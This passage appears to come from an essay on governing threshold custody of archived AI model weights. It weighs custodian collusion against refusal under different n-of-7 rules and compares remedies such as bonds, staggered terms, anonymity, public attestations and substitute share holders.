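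Most custodians of an old chatbot probably won't want the key. They are more likely to stay away, because attending means travel, legal advice and a risk of blame. A custodian also has no reason to attend if it expects five others to come, or if it expects nobody to.

The foundation can end the waiting by assigning five custodians and two reserves to each request, in rotation. It should pay everyone who reviews the request, whatever they decide, since paying only for approvals would encourage custodians to approve. A custodian that misses the deadline could lose part of its bond, but one that refuses and gives its reasons should keep all of it.

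### Raising the threshold, and remedies that leave it alone

Raising the threshold makes it harder for custodians to collude, but it also means fewer of them can block a valid request by refusing. For the table below, suppose each custodian independently has a 10% chance of joining a plot and a 10% chance of refusing a valid request. The buyers again pay $50 million.

| Rule | Each colluder's cut | Chance that enough join a plot | Chance that enough refuse |
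|---|---|---|---|
| 3-of-7 | $16.7 million | 2.6% | 0.02% |
| 4-of-7 | $12.5 million | 0.27% | 0.27% |
| 5-of-7 | $10 million | 0.02% | 2.6% |
| 6-of-7 | $8.3 million | 0.0006% | 15% |
| 7-of-7 | $7.1 million | 0.00001% | 52% |

Raising the number of colluders needed from four to seven reduces each one's cut by less than half, so the smaller payoff deters collusion less than the difficulty of finding enough willing partners. With seven custodians, a threshold above five makes the risk of refusal hard to accept. A developer can further reduce the risks of both collusion and refusal only by changing something other than the threshold.

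| Remedy | Effect on collusion | Effect on refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Bonds | Colluders lose more if caught | Custodians pay for ignoring a request |
| Staggered terms | Plotters have less time to build trust | A stubborn custodian leaves on schedule |
| Anonymity | Plotters have trouble finding each other | Officials have trouble finding custodians |
| Published attestations | Plotters have to lie in public | Changes of attitude show up earlier |
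| Substitute holders | None, or more risk if they already hold shares | Someone can replace a custodian that refuses |

Locking up a $2 million bond for each of seven custodians costs about $560,000 a year at 4% interest. That is over five times the running costs estimated earlier, and many universities couldn't afford a bond that size. Yakira, Grayevsky and Asayag (2019), in *Rational Threshold Cryptosystems*, propose an escrow service that confiscates rule-breakers' deposits and redistributes them, and note that a public blockchain could run it. But no program can detect that five custodians met in secret, so an archive would still need arbitrators to decide who had broken the rules.

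With staggered terms, one custodian might leave each year while the others reshare with a newcomer. After three years, at most four of the original seven would remain. But more than 30 institutions would hold a share over 30 years, and five that had served together could keep copies of their old shares and combine them later. Former custodians also have no future fees to lose. Terms of 14 years, with one replacement every two years, seem a reasonable compromise.

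Anonymity makes custodians much less accountable. Outsiders can't check whether anonymous custodians are independent, and a researcher whose request they ignore doesn't know whom to complain about. Anonymous custodians also have no reputation to lose. In the earlier example, removing the $8 million of other losses cuts the expected penalty from $1 million to $200,000, so collusion stays profitable for about five years and eight months instead of three years and four months. Someone still has to know who the custodians are, and that person could sell the list. A buyer might not need the list, since Goyal and colleagues' collector finds sellers by advertising.

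*How to Prevent Trustee Collusion in Key Recovery Systems* describes personal backups whose trustees don't know they hold a share until someone asks for it. An archive's custodians have to sign a contract and test their shares every year, so they know they hold them. It seems better to publish the institutions' names and keep only their employees' names and the safes' locations private.

A named executive at each custodian would publish an annual attestation that the custodian still has its share, has shown it to nobody and knows of no secret request to open the archive. The attestation would not prove these claims, but an executive who was colluding would have to sign a lie and could later face a fraud claim. A custodian under a secrecy order would need legal advice on what it could say. Custodians could also publish their conditions for approving a request, which would make an unexplained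 refusal easier to recognise.

Substitute custodians can hold spare shares or wait without any. Suppose each custodian has a substitute with a copy of its share, and every custodian and substitute has a 10% chance of colluding and a 10% chance of refusing. If opening the weights takes five of seven shares, the substitutes reduce the chance that refusals block an opening from 2.6% to about 0.003%, but raise the chance that enough people collude to open the weights from 0.02% to 0.37%. That trade-off may be acceptable for an ordinary model but not for a dangerous one.

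A substitute that holds no share until the custodians reshare adds no such risk. But resharing takes five willing custodians, so it can't help once three have refused. The others should therefore bring in a substitute after the first unjustified refusal, even if they still have enough shares to open the archive.
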